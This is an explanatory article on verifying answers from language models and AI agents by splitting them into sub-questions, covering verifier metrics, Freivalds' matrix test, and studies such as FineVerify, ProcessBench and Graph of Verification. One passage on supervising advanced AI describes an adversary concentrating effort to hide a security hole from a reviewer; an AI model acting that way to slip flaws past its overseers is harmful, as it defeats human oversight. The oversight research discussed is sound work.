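# Verification by decomposition: checking an answer through sub-questions instead of solving the task again

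## Three ways to verify an answer

In verification by decomposition, a person or program checks an answer by writing narrower questions that bear on whether it is right, answering each one, and combining the results into a verdict. This differs from judging the whole answer at once or doing the task again. Most current research applies the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, open files and run commands over many steps. These systems produce proofs, research reports and code faster than experts can read them, so experts need help separating good answers from bad ones. Researchers usually call the person or model that produced an answer the solver, and the person, model or program that decides whether to accept it the verifier.

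In an invented example, a solver is asked which botanist came from Graz, won the Lindqvist Medal, worked at the botanical garden in Lisbon and published a first monograph in 1931. The solver searches for an hour and answers "Marta Oberlin". Oberlin meets the first three conditions, but her first monograph appeared in 1934, so the answer is wrong, though the error is easy to miss. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI search agents, whose wrong answers can satisfy some of a question's conditions while failing others.

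The verification method that takes the least work is a whole-answer check, which papers often call holistic. The verifier reads the question, the name and perhaps the solver's notes, and returns one verdict or one score. In this case it sees a botanist from the right city with the right medal and the right employer, plus a note about a monograph from the early 1930s, and it passes the answer, since nothing required it to check the year. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single score forces a model to carry out many implicit checks at once, which makes scores noisy and hard to compare between candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a related problem with judging an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps. A verifier given a compound question often focuses on whichever factor stands out most in the prompt. The paper's remedy was to score coding agents on three simpler criteria (whether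 the work met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of failure signals) and average the scores. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and the average of the three gave 78.3%, a small gain.

Re-solving means doing the task again. The verifier reads only the question, runs its own search and compares the botanist it finds with the original answer. If the names differ, at least one search went wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If the second search also ends at Oberlin, the verifier accepts the answer. This takes about as long as the original hour of work, and it only helps if the second attempt goes wrong in different places from the first. A verifier that starts from the list of medal winners and filters for Graz will probably find Oberlin again, and may well stop there. Majority voting, where a model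 makes many attempts and the most common answer wins, extends the same idea and has the same weakness.

A decomposed check starts from the question and the proposed name. The verifier writes four sub-questions: whether Oberlin came from Graz, whether she won the medal, whether she worked in Lisbon, and when her first monograph appeared. It looks each one up and returns three passes and one failure, along with the library catalogue entry that dates the monograph to 1934. Because the answer must meet all four conditions, the verifier can reject Oberlin on one failure without finding the right botanist. Zhao and colleagues built a similar system. Their verifier labels each sub-question "supported", "contradicted" or "not found", scores the first label 1 and the other two 0, and averages the scores. Oberlin would score 0.75. A botanist who met every condition would score 1, and the system would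 stop searching.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can err in two directions. A false acceptance passes a wrong answer, and a false rejection fails a right one. Suppose two verifiers, one lenient and one strict, judge the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 88 | 78 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 2 | 12 |
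| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 90% for the lenient verifier and 86% for the strict one. Error recall, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, is 20% for the lenient verifier and 80% for the strict one. Precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong, is 2 out of 4 for the lenient verifier and 8 out of 20 for the strict one. F1 combines precision and error recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high. The lenient verifier's F1 is 0.29 and the strict one's is 0.53.

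So the verifier with the higher accuracy missed eight of the ten errors. Accepting all 100 answers without reading them would also give 90% accuracy. When most answers are right, accuracy mainly reflects how readily a verifier accepts answers.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A judge that recognized 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about one in six valid items.

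A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language-model judges rated explanations of why someone's request had failed. When the prompt asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings only weakly predicted whether a person who followed the explanation would then succeed. Their AUROC, the probability that an explanation that leads to success is rated above one that doesn't, was 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the prompt asked only whether changing exactly the facts named would make the request succeed, one judge reached 0.97 on a subset of the cases.

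F1 also has a flaw, because its formula leaves out right answers that the verifier accepts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with 1,000 items, 8.3% of them safety violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms, and both accuracy and F1 ranked it higher. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on right answers and the success rate on wrong ones, because it does not depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers. The lenient verifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of 59%, and the strict one has 83%. Balanced accuracy weighs the two rates equally, so it suits comparing judges better than it suits a user for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

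Papers also differ in which verdict they call "positive". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts acceptance as positive, so its false positives are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The paper subtracts the solver's accuracy from that precision to get the verifier gain, which measures how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the unfiltered ones. The lenient verifier accepts 96 answers, 88 of them right, for a gain of under 2 percentage points. The strict one accepts 80, 78 of them right, for a gain of 7.5 points.

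On hard research problems, the imbalance is reversed. Few candidate solutions are right, so a verifier that rejects everything has high accuracy but loses every right one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore caps the share of right answers that the verifier may reject, then maximizes error recall. Suppose 1 candidate proof in 20 is right and the verifier rejects 5% of the right ones. By the paper's formula for expert workload, an expert has to read 13 accepted proofs for every right one among them if error recall is 40%, and 5 if it is 80%.

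### The four stages of a decomposed check

A decomposed check splits the judgment into sub-questions, chooses which to pursue, answers those, and combines the results. The check could fail to catch Oberlin at any of these stages.

A careless split might produce the sub-question "Did she publish a monograph in the early 1930s?", to which the answer is yes. It might also omit the monograph, a failure of coverage because the sub-questions no longer test everything that must hold for the answer to be right. If the verifier has time for only two lookups, the result depends on which two it picks, since the medal and the employer will both pass. A verifier that takes the publication date from the solver's notes, without opening the catalogue, will repeat any error in them. Even four correct findings don't help if the combination rule accepts any candidate who meets three of the four conditions.

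The idea of verifying by questioning is older than language models. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes a verifier with limited computing power who questions a prover with unlimited power, and who will almost never accept a false statement whatever the prover does. The paper compares this to a classroom, where listeners can interrupt at the crucial points of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends this model to verifiers who make mistakes. The idea moved into AI safety with two papers about tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI on such tasks by combining answers to easier sub-questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei,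 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue until the dispute comes down to a point that a human can settle. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a language model carries out the whole procedure on its own draft. It drafts an answer, plans questions about it, answers them and revises. On requests such as naming politicians from a given city, the share of correct names in the model's lists rose from 17% to as much as 36%.

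### The claim behind the method

Much of the recent case for decomposition rests on the claim that an agent judging a complex research task as a whole tends to solve it again, and so makes the same errors as the solver. Wan, Fang and colleagues stated this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (January 2026). Their system, DeepVerifier, instead asks small questions, such as whether a particular source states a particular claim.

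This claim needs testing, and it combines two statements, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that verifiers slide into re-solving, which Wan and colleagues report as an observation from their own runs. The second is that re-solving repeats the original error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in a quite different field. Six fairly small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions about medical images from five datasets. When a model answered wrongly, it tried again with its first answer hidden. In 79.0% of these cases, the new answer was the same as the original mistake or compatible with it. Showing the model its answer and asking for a verdict was little better, since the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

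In that experiment each model re-solved its own failures, and a different verifier might do better. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that verifier gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Some of the apparent weakness of re-solving may therefore come from asking the same model twice, a problem that a decomposed check with a single model would share.

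A narrower question would not necessarily have caught the error either. When a model's second attempt disagreed with an answer it had accepted, Jin and colleagues had the model check the image for the one visual detail that separated the two answers, without seeing either. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. Nie and colleagues found a larger difference on research-level mathematics. A model that separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.68 reached 0.90 when asked to decide whether one proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. For the 0.90 result, though, the model was given a suspected error, and finding one is a substantial task in itself.

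## Why checking can be easier than solving, and where it is not

Checking an answer through sub-questions saves effort only if answering them takes less work than doing the original task. Some tasks are easier to check than to solve even before they are split. This is usually called asymmetry of verification, and it means that checking a proposed answer takes less work than finding one, or succeeds more often. A check that takes less work isn't always more reliable, because a verifier can reach a verdict quickly and still be wrong.

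### Factoring and matrix products

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them, a person can divide by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one works, which happens at the 24th prime, 89. Someone given the answer "89 × 97" needs one multiplication to check the product and a few short divisions to confirm that both factors are prime. The gap between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, while finding the pair from its product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that.

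Checking a product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is also easier than computing it, though less obviously so. Each entry of the product AB combines one row of A with one column of B. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for a claimed product C that is faster than multiplying A by B again and comparing the results. In the version taught in an algorithms course at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (UIUC, 2019), the verifier tosses a coin to set each entry of a list r to 0 or 1, then compares A(Br) with Cr.

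Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A solver says that the product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The verifier tosses two coins and gets r = (1, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that gives (41, 93). Multiplying C by r gives (41, 94). The two results differ, so C is wrong, and the verifier has found this out without computing AB. There are four possible lists, and two of them expose the error:

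| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

One round therefore misses this error half the time. Each further round, with fresh coin tosses, halves the chance of missing it, so ten rounds miss it once in 1,024 times and twenty rounds less than once in a million. When C is right, the two sides always agree, so the test never rejects a correct C.

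The chance of a miss is at most one half for any wrong matrix of any size. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* gives a short proof. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. Entry i is the nonzero entry of D times the j-th coin toss, plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever those other tosses were, at most one of the two values of the j-th toss makes the total zero, so the chance of a miss is at most one half.

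One round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017). For matrices with n rows and columns, that is about 3n² multiplications of single numbers, against n³ for computing the product by the schoolbook method. In the small example, the test takes more multiplications than computing the product, 12 against 8. With 1,000 rows and columns, it takes 3 million against a billion, and even twenty rounds need only about a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) put the exponent of the best one at about 2.37, still well above the test's exponent of 2.

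The test works so well because its comparison uses every entry of C. If the verifier instead used the same 3 million multiplications to recompute randomly chosen entries, at 1,000 multiplications each, it could check only 3,000 of the million entries and would miss a single wrong entry 99.7% of the time. Both methods replace one large question with smaller ones, and nearly all the difference in error recall comes from which smaller questions the verifier asks.

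The coin tosses also matter because a solver that knew the verifier always used (1, 0) could put any error in the second column of C and pass. *Gaussian Variant* describes a similar weakness in a deterministic scheme that compares checksums, where infinitely many error patterns pass even for two-by-two matrices. Freivalds' bound of one half covers every wrong matrix, including one that a hostile solver designed, provided the verifier tosses the coins after receiving C.

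*Maverick* (2026), which uses the test to check language-model computations that a user has delegated, points out that it saves no real work when a matrix is multiplied by a single list of numbers. Checking that product takes about as much work as computing it. Some papers on language models overlook the test. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, describe confirming the product of two large matrices as essentially as much work as the multiplication, and Lu and colleagues also write that a matrix product offers no shortcut. Both claims are wrong for large matrices, though very small products do offer no shortcut.

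### Certificates and the class NP

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that is short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Among the numbers −11, −6, 2, 4 and 16, the selection −6, 2 and 4 adds up to zero, which anyone can confirm with two additions. Finding that selection may mean going through all 31 possible selections, and a list of a hundred numbers has more than 10³⁰. There are faster methods than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every list. Whether every problem in NP can be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be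 no.

If the 4 is replaced with a 3, no selection adds up to zero any more. A solver who reports this is right but has no short proof to offer. NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers, and whether they always exist for "no" answers is another open problem. Wrong answers raise the same difficulty. If a solver insists that a selection exists and offers −6, 2 and 3, the verifier adds them up, gets −1 and rejects the selection. That rules out one selection but doesn't refute the claim that some selection works.

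*Grading the Graders* (2026) applies this point to the verifiers commonly used with language models. Substituting a solution back into the problem can confirm that it works, but it can't prove that the solver found every solution. For example, if the task is to find every number whose square is 9, substitution confirms 3 but doesn't reveal that −3 is missing.

Membership in NP is also a poor guide to how well a language model will verify answers. It limits how fast the checking work grows in the worst case, for a checker that makes no mistakes. A model adding forty numbers may make a mistake, and the theory does not predict how often. NP membership also does not reflect some savings that matter in practice. Freivalds' test checks a matrix product faster than multiplying the matrices again, but the problem's classification stays the same because both multiplying and checking already take polynomial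 time.

### Wei's essay and "verifier's law"

For most everyday tasks, people can only estimate how much easier checking is than solving. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei places familiar tasks on a scale by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku is at the easy end, and so is a website like Instagram, because any user can see that the site works even though a team of engineers needs years to write it. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, because checking the sum takes about as long as computing it. At the hard end, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes years, though proposing one takes only a moment.

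In the Instagram example, how easy the site is to check depends on what "working" means. A user can confirm that photos load, but confirming that the site doesn't leak passwords is much harder. Zeng and colleagues use freedom from security holes as their example of something that is hard to verify in code. The asymmetry between solving and checking therefore depends on both the task and the standard of correctness.

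Wei argues that preparation can make checking easier relative to solving. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check the common answers but not the obscure ones. Somebody also has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and can then use them to check any number of answers.

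Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties of a task help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a machine can check many solutions at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. This training needs many scores, so quick and accurate scoring speeds it up. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and tries again. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, which has all five properties.

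Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law is also about training, where a noisy check can be good enough because random errors tend to average out over many examples. The same check can still be too unreliable to settle whether one particular answer is right.

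### What checking costs in web search

Wei's essay also mentions BrowseComp, a set of about 1,200 difficult web-search questions that he helped write. Solving one can require visiting hundreds of websites, while checking an answer only requires searching to see whether it meets the question's conditions. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference by running three models as search agents, then prompting each one to check a proposed answer with the same search tool. Each cell in the table gives the average number of tool calls used to search for an answer, followed by the average number used to verify one. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart, and GAIA contains more general assistant tasks.

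| Benchmark | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

The largest and smallest ratios both came from K2, which made six times as many calls when searching as when verifying on BrowseComp-zh, and almost the same number on GAIA. On a fourth benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, searches took only 3 to 13 calls. Zeng and colleagues judged solving and verifying about equally hard there and didn't use a verifier. Verifying saves the most calls when the search is long.

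These figures measure effort, not accuracy. On a single attempt, GLM-4.5 answered between 19% and 27% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, depending on whether the system pushed it to keep searching. Its searches therefore usually led to a wrong answer, and its verification could also reach a wrong verdict.

A fairer comparison is how much accuracy an agent gains per extra tool call from verifying and from searching more. With eight attempts per question and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 scored 35.7%. Increasing to 32 attempts took about 560 more tool calls and raised the score to 40.8%. Verifying the original eight answers and weighting the votes by the verifier's confidence took about 100 more calls and raised it to 45%. The test used a sample of 100 questions, so the gap between the two methods amounts to only about four questions, but searching more took over five times as many extra calls.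 In 32 attempts, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once on 67% of the questions, but majority voting failed to select it on more than a third of those.

A good searcher isn't necessarily a good verifier. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model designed for long searches, answered 43% of the BrowseComp questions correctly on its own. It was poor at verifying answers, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5, a much weaker searcher, check them. Together the two models answered 69% correctly.

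### Where models verify worse than they solve

A search agent can check an answer by opening a page, but when a model has only its own reasoning to go on, checking can be harder than solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This is striking because a verifier can have better odds when guessing. It would get half its verdicts right on an even mix of right and wrong answers, while a solver guessing among four options would get only a quarter right.

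The models in that study accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they overlooked small errors in nearly correct solutions. Both tendencies would make a wrong answer like Marta Oberlin more likely to pass. Explicit criteria improved the models' accuracy, which fits the case for narrower questions, though listing criteria in one prompt differs from checking each one separately.

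How much verification helps also depends on the kind of task. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that verification accuracy was highest, relative to solving accuracy, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles. In one of the puzzles, 3SAT, the solver must find a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions, so the verifier can test each condition in turn. Verification helped less with common sense, science and general knowledge because, according to Lu and colleagues, judging such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. However, their models had only the question and the answer to judge from. A verifier with access to a library catalogue could quickly look up the date of a monograph that the solver had to recall.

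Strong models may gain so little from checking their own work because they already check it while solving, so a separate round repeats what they have just done. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appear in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These keyword counts show that frequent checking phrases and small gains occur together, but not that one causes the other.

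Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, lists translation and pulling one figure out of a particular table in each of a million PDFs as tasks where checking takes nearly as much work as solving. Yang argues that having a second model verify the first is circular in such cases, because the second faces almost the same problem. In the PDF example, though, the work of checking depends on what the solver provides. A verifier given only the figure has to find the table again, but one also given the page and cell can go straight there. The page reference then works much like a certificate, although it doesn't show whether the solver should have used another table with a similar heading.

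In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of problem difficulty, solver strength and verifier strength, which a single accuracy figure combines. Fifteen models solved problems from 12 benchmarks and judged one another's answers. They classed a problem as easy if most of the models' attempts at it succeeded.

Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggest this is likely because verifiers tended to write their own solution and compare it with the given answer. On hard problems their own solution was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. This gives some independent support to the observation by Wan and colleagues that verifiers slide into re-solving, although the harm here is false rejections.

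The solver's strength mainly affected how well verifiers judged wrong answers. When checking mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so both solvers' errors came from the same problems. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which the verifier could notice. Strong solvers carried an early mistake through consistently, so their wrong solutions read like good ones. If that pattern continues, whole-answer checks will miss a larger share of errors as solvers improve.

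A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and those that were better at solving problems were only slightly better at judging answers. The models in the study are old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

### The dispute over verification in general

Plans for supervising advanced AI often assume that checking its work will be easier than doing it, and alignment researchers have argued online about whether this holds in general. Skeptics point out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. They argue that appeals to P versus NP rely on a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Everyday experience is biased in the same way, they argue,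 because people prefer to delegate work that they can check.

The other side replies that the counterexample is about a verifier who must classify every answer, and that a verifier who can refuse unclear answers has an easier job. A customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need a precise instrument to measure a pile that is barely over six inches, because they can ask for more sand.

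That reply is weaker against an adversary. Someone who wants to hide a security hole can put all their effort into one spot, while the reviewer has to check the whole program. They will also avoid anything that looks unclear, so the reviewer has no reason to send it back. Defenders of the asymmetry answer that a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that a second AI can search for it. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* makes the same argument about ordinary bugs: people struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a model, but they can judge much more easily whether one suspected bug is real.

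Critics object that confirming and fixing reported bugs one by one never shows that none are left. They also argue that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognize even when shown them, people would rarely notice such cases, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Experiments that test human judges with deliberately misleading arguments are relevant to the second objection.

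The first objection seems right, and it limits what the bug-finding argument can support. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject an answer, but accepting it requires some assurance about every place where a flaw could be, which gives an adversary the advantage. Freivalds' test provides that assurance for matrix products with little computation. It can do so because their correctness is exactly defined and a random question can involve every entry, but nobody has a comparable question for a research report.

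### When splitting creates an asymmetry

Even when checking a whole answer is no easier than solving the task, the task can be split into parts that are easier to check than to solve. Zeng and colleagues quote a BrowseComp question about a 1992 video game. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Judging a proposed title from memory takes roughly the same knowledge as answering the question. But a model can check each condition separately with a handful of searches, starting with a simple search for the game's release date.

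Decomposition works only if checking all the parts takes less work than doing the task did. Splitting the sum of two 900-digit numbers into 900 columns makes each step easy and may reduce the verifier's mistakes, but it saves no work, because checking every column amounts to adding the numbers again.

The sub-questions must also be enough together to show that the whole answer is correct. Suppose a solver sorts the list 9, 3, 7, 4 and returns 3, 7, 7, 9. A verifier that compares each number with the next will correctly find them all in order, but the answer is wrong because the 4 is missing and there is an extra 7. The verifier also needs to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. For sorting, these two checks are a complete test, and it is easy to see why. For a code base or a research report, people have to use judgment to choose the questions, and an answer can pass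 them all but still have an error that none of them covers.

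## Splitting the task: how large each part is and how much context it carries

The way a verifier splits an answer determines which errors it can find. It can split the answer by the requirements in the question, the claims in the answer, the steps of the reasoning, or modules with their own explicit assumptions. It also has to choose the size of each part (granularity) and how much of the surrounding answer to read while checking that part (context scope).

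### Four ways to split

The sub-questions about Marta Oberlin came from the requirements in the question, and Zhao and colleagues' FineVerify splits the task the same way. Splitting by requirement works even when the answer is a single name with no explanation, but it ignores anything the question didn't ask about. If the solver falsely adds that Oberlin discovered a species of orchid, no requirement covers that claim, so the verifier can still accept the answer.

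Splitting by claims starts from the answer instead. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) uses a passage about a surfer named Owen, who badly hurt his head in Hawaii in 2015, had to take a break because of the injury, returned in 2017, and has competed at the highest level ever since. A verifier can look up each claim, but this won't reveal what the passage leaves out, such as a second injury. Splitting can also lose the connections between claims. The injury and the break could both be real even if the injury didn't cause the break. One of the smaller claims in the paper's example is only that Owen has continued to compete since 2017, which would be true even if he had dropped to minor contests.

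Reasoning divides naturally into steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's attempt to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get 208. It then turns 208 into −28 by claiming that cos (180° − θ) equals cos θ, when it equals −cos θ, and finally replaces −28 with 28. The right answer is 152, but a verifier can find the mistake without knowing that. However, some solutions are wrong even though every step is right. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) lists missing steps and planning errors as errors that belong to a solution as a whole. A solution with missing steps might stop before the final value, and one with a planning error might solve for the wrong variable.

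Some answers come in modules that state their own assumptions, as when a mathematician divides a long proof into lemmas. Suppose a solver claims that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime number p. One module assumes that p is odd and shows that p² − 1 is divisible by 8. Another assumes that p is not a multiple of 3 and shows that p² − 1 is divisible by 3. Both modules are correct, and a verifier can check each without reading the other. But the claim is false for 2, which is not odd (2² − 1 = 3), and for 3, which is a multiple of 3 (3² − 1 = 8). So the verifier also has to check that each module's assumptions hold wherever the solver uses it, and that the module doesn't rely on unstated assumptions.

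### Reasoning as a graph

Steps and modules depend on one another, so a verifier needs an order in which to check them and a rule for what follows when one fails. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides both. It treats reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, in which points are connected by arrows. Each point is a statement, which can be a fact from the problem, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer. An arrow from one statement to another means that the second relies directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so no statement can support itself, even indirectly.

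The verifier puts the statements in topological order, meaning that each one comes after everything it relies on. There may be several such orders, and any of them will do. It then works through the list with this rule:

A statement holds if (1) every premise it relies on holds, and (2) it follows from those premises.

A language model judges the second condition. The first only requires keeping track of earlier results, since the verifier has already checked the premises. Statements that don't rely on earlier ones must agree with the problem or with established knowledge. The verifier stops at the first failure and reports it as the location of the error. It accepts the answer only if every statement passes.

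The remaining choices are granularity and context scope. At the finest granularity, the verifier checks one equation or fact at a time. It can also group consecutive statements into a block, such as a paragraph or a lemma, as long as the blocks keep the topological order and each contains a complete piece of reasoning. If one block contains everything, the method becomes a whole-answer check. For context, the verifier can read either the direct premises of the part it is checking or all earlier parts that have passed verification. Reading only the direct premises leaves out irrelevant text but requires identifying those premises correctly.

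Fang and colleagues recommend small parts and minimal context for formal, well-structured reasoning, and larger blocks with more context for ordinary prose. They tested one case of each.

### A number triangle

The structured case was a number triangle. The solver starts with a row of numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and repeats this until one number is left. With the four inputs 2718, 1414, 3141 and 1618, there are six sums. Suppose the solver gets one digit of the second sum wrong, writing 4565 where it should be 4555, and carries on from there:

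| Solver's sum | Premises hold? | Addition right? | Statement holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2718 + 1414 = 4132 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1414 + 3141 = 4565 | yes | no | no |
| 3141 + 1618 = 4759 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4132 + 4565 = 8697 | no | yes | no |
| 4565 + 4759 = 9324 | no | yes | no |
| 8697 + 9324 = 18021 | no | yes | no |

The last line adds its inputs correctly, but the total is wrong because an input is wrong (the true total is 18,001). A verifier that checked only whether each line follows from its inputs would pass it, so the rule also requires the premises to hold. In practice, the verifier would stop at the second line.

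Fang and colleagues generated 500 triangles each with two, four, six and eight four-digit inputs. Each triangle had a 50% chance of containing an error, which a program introduced by changing one digit of one sum. Four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, then checked the triangles, either whole or one sum at a time with only the two numbers to be added as context.

The F1 in this test, unlike the one in the first section, combines the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts with the share of wrong solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. A verifier that rejects a wrong triangle but picks the wrong line as the first error gets no credit for that triangle. Each cell gives the F1 for checking the whole triangle, followed by the F1 for checking each sum.

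| Verifier | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 / 97.1 | 89.5 / 89.6 | 72.8 / 84.8 | 51.5 / 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 99.0 | 94.2 / 95.1 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 62.9 / 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 99.8 | 97.0 / 99.4 | 80.6 / 95.8 | 56.3 / 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 / 98.7 | 93.3 / 97.9 | 46.3 / 98.1 | 49.5 / 98.1 |

With two inputs, the triangle has only one sum, so there is nothing to split, and checking the whole answer worked slightly better for the two largest models. With eight inputs, the triangle has 28 sums. The largest model's score fell to 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once but stayed at 98.1 when it checked each sum separately.

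The prompt for the whole-answer check included an instruction to examine every equation individually, and the model's written reasoning looked as if it had done so. At least with these models, therefore, asking for many checks in one response was a poor substitute for running them separately.

The gain came entirely from reliability, because checking all 28 sums takes as many additions as solving the triangle. The test also suited decomposition unusually well, because the program that made the triangles supplied the split and every possible error was inside one of the sums. Most reasoning is written as prose, so the verifier has to find the parts itself.

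### ProcessBench and checking by paragraph

ProcessBench, the source of the cosine example, tests verifiers on 3,400 prose solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Three experts read each solution at first, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during this process. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

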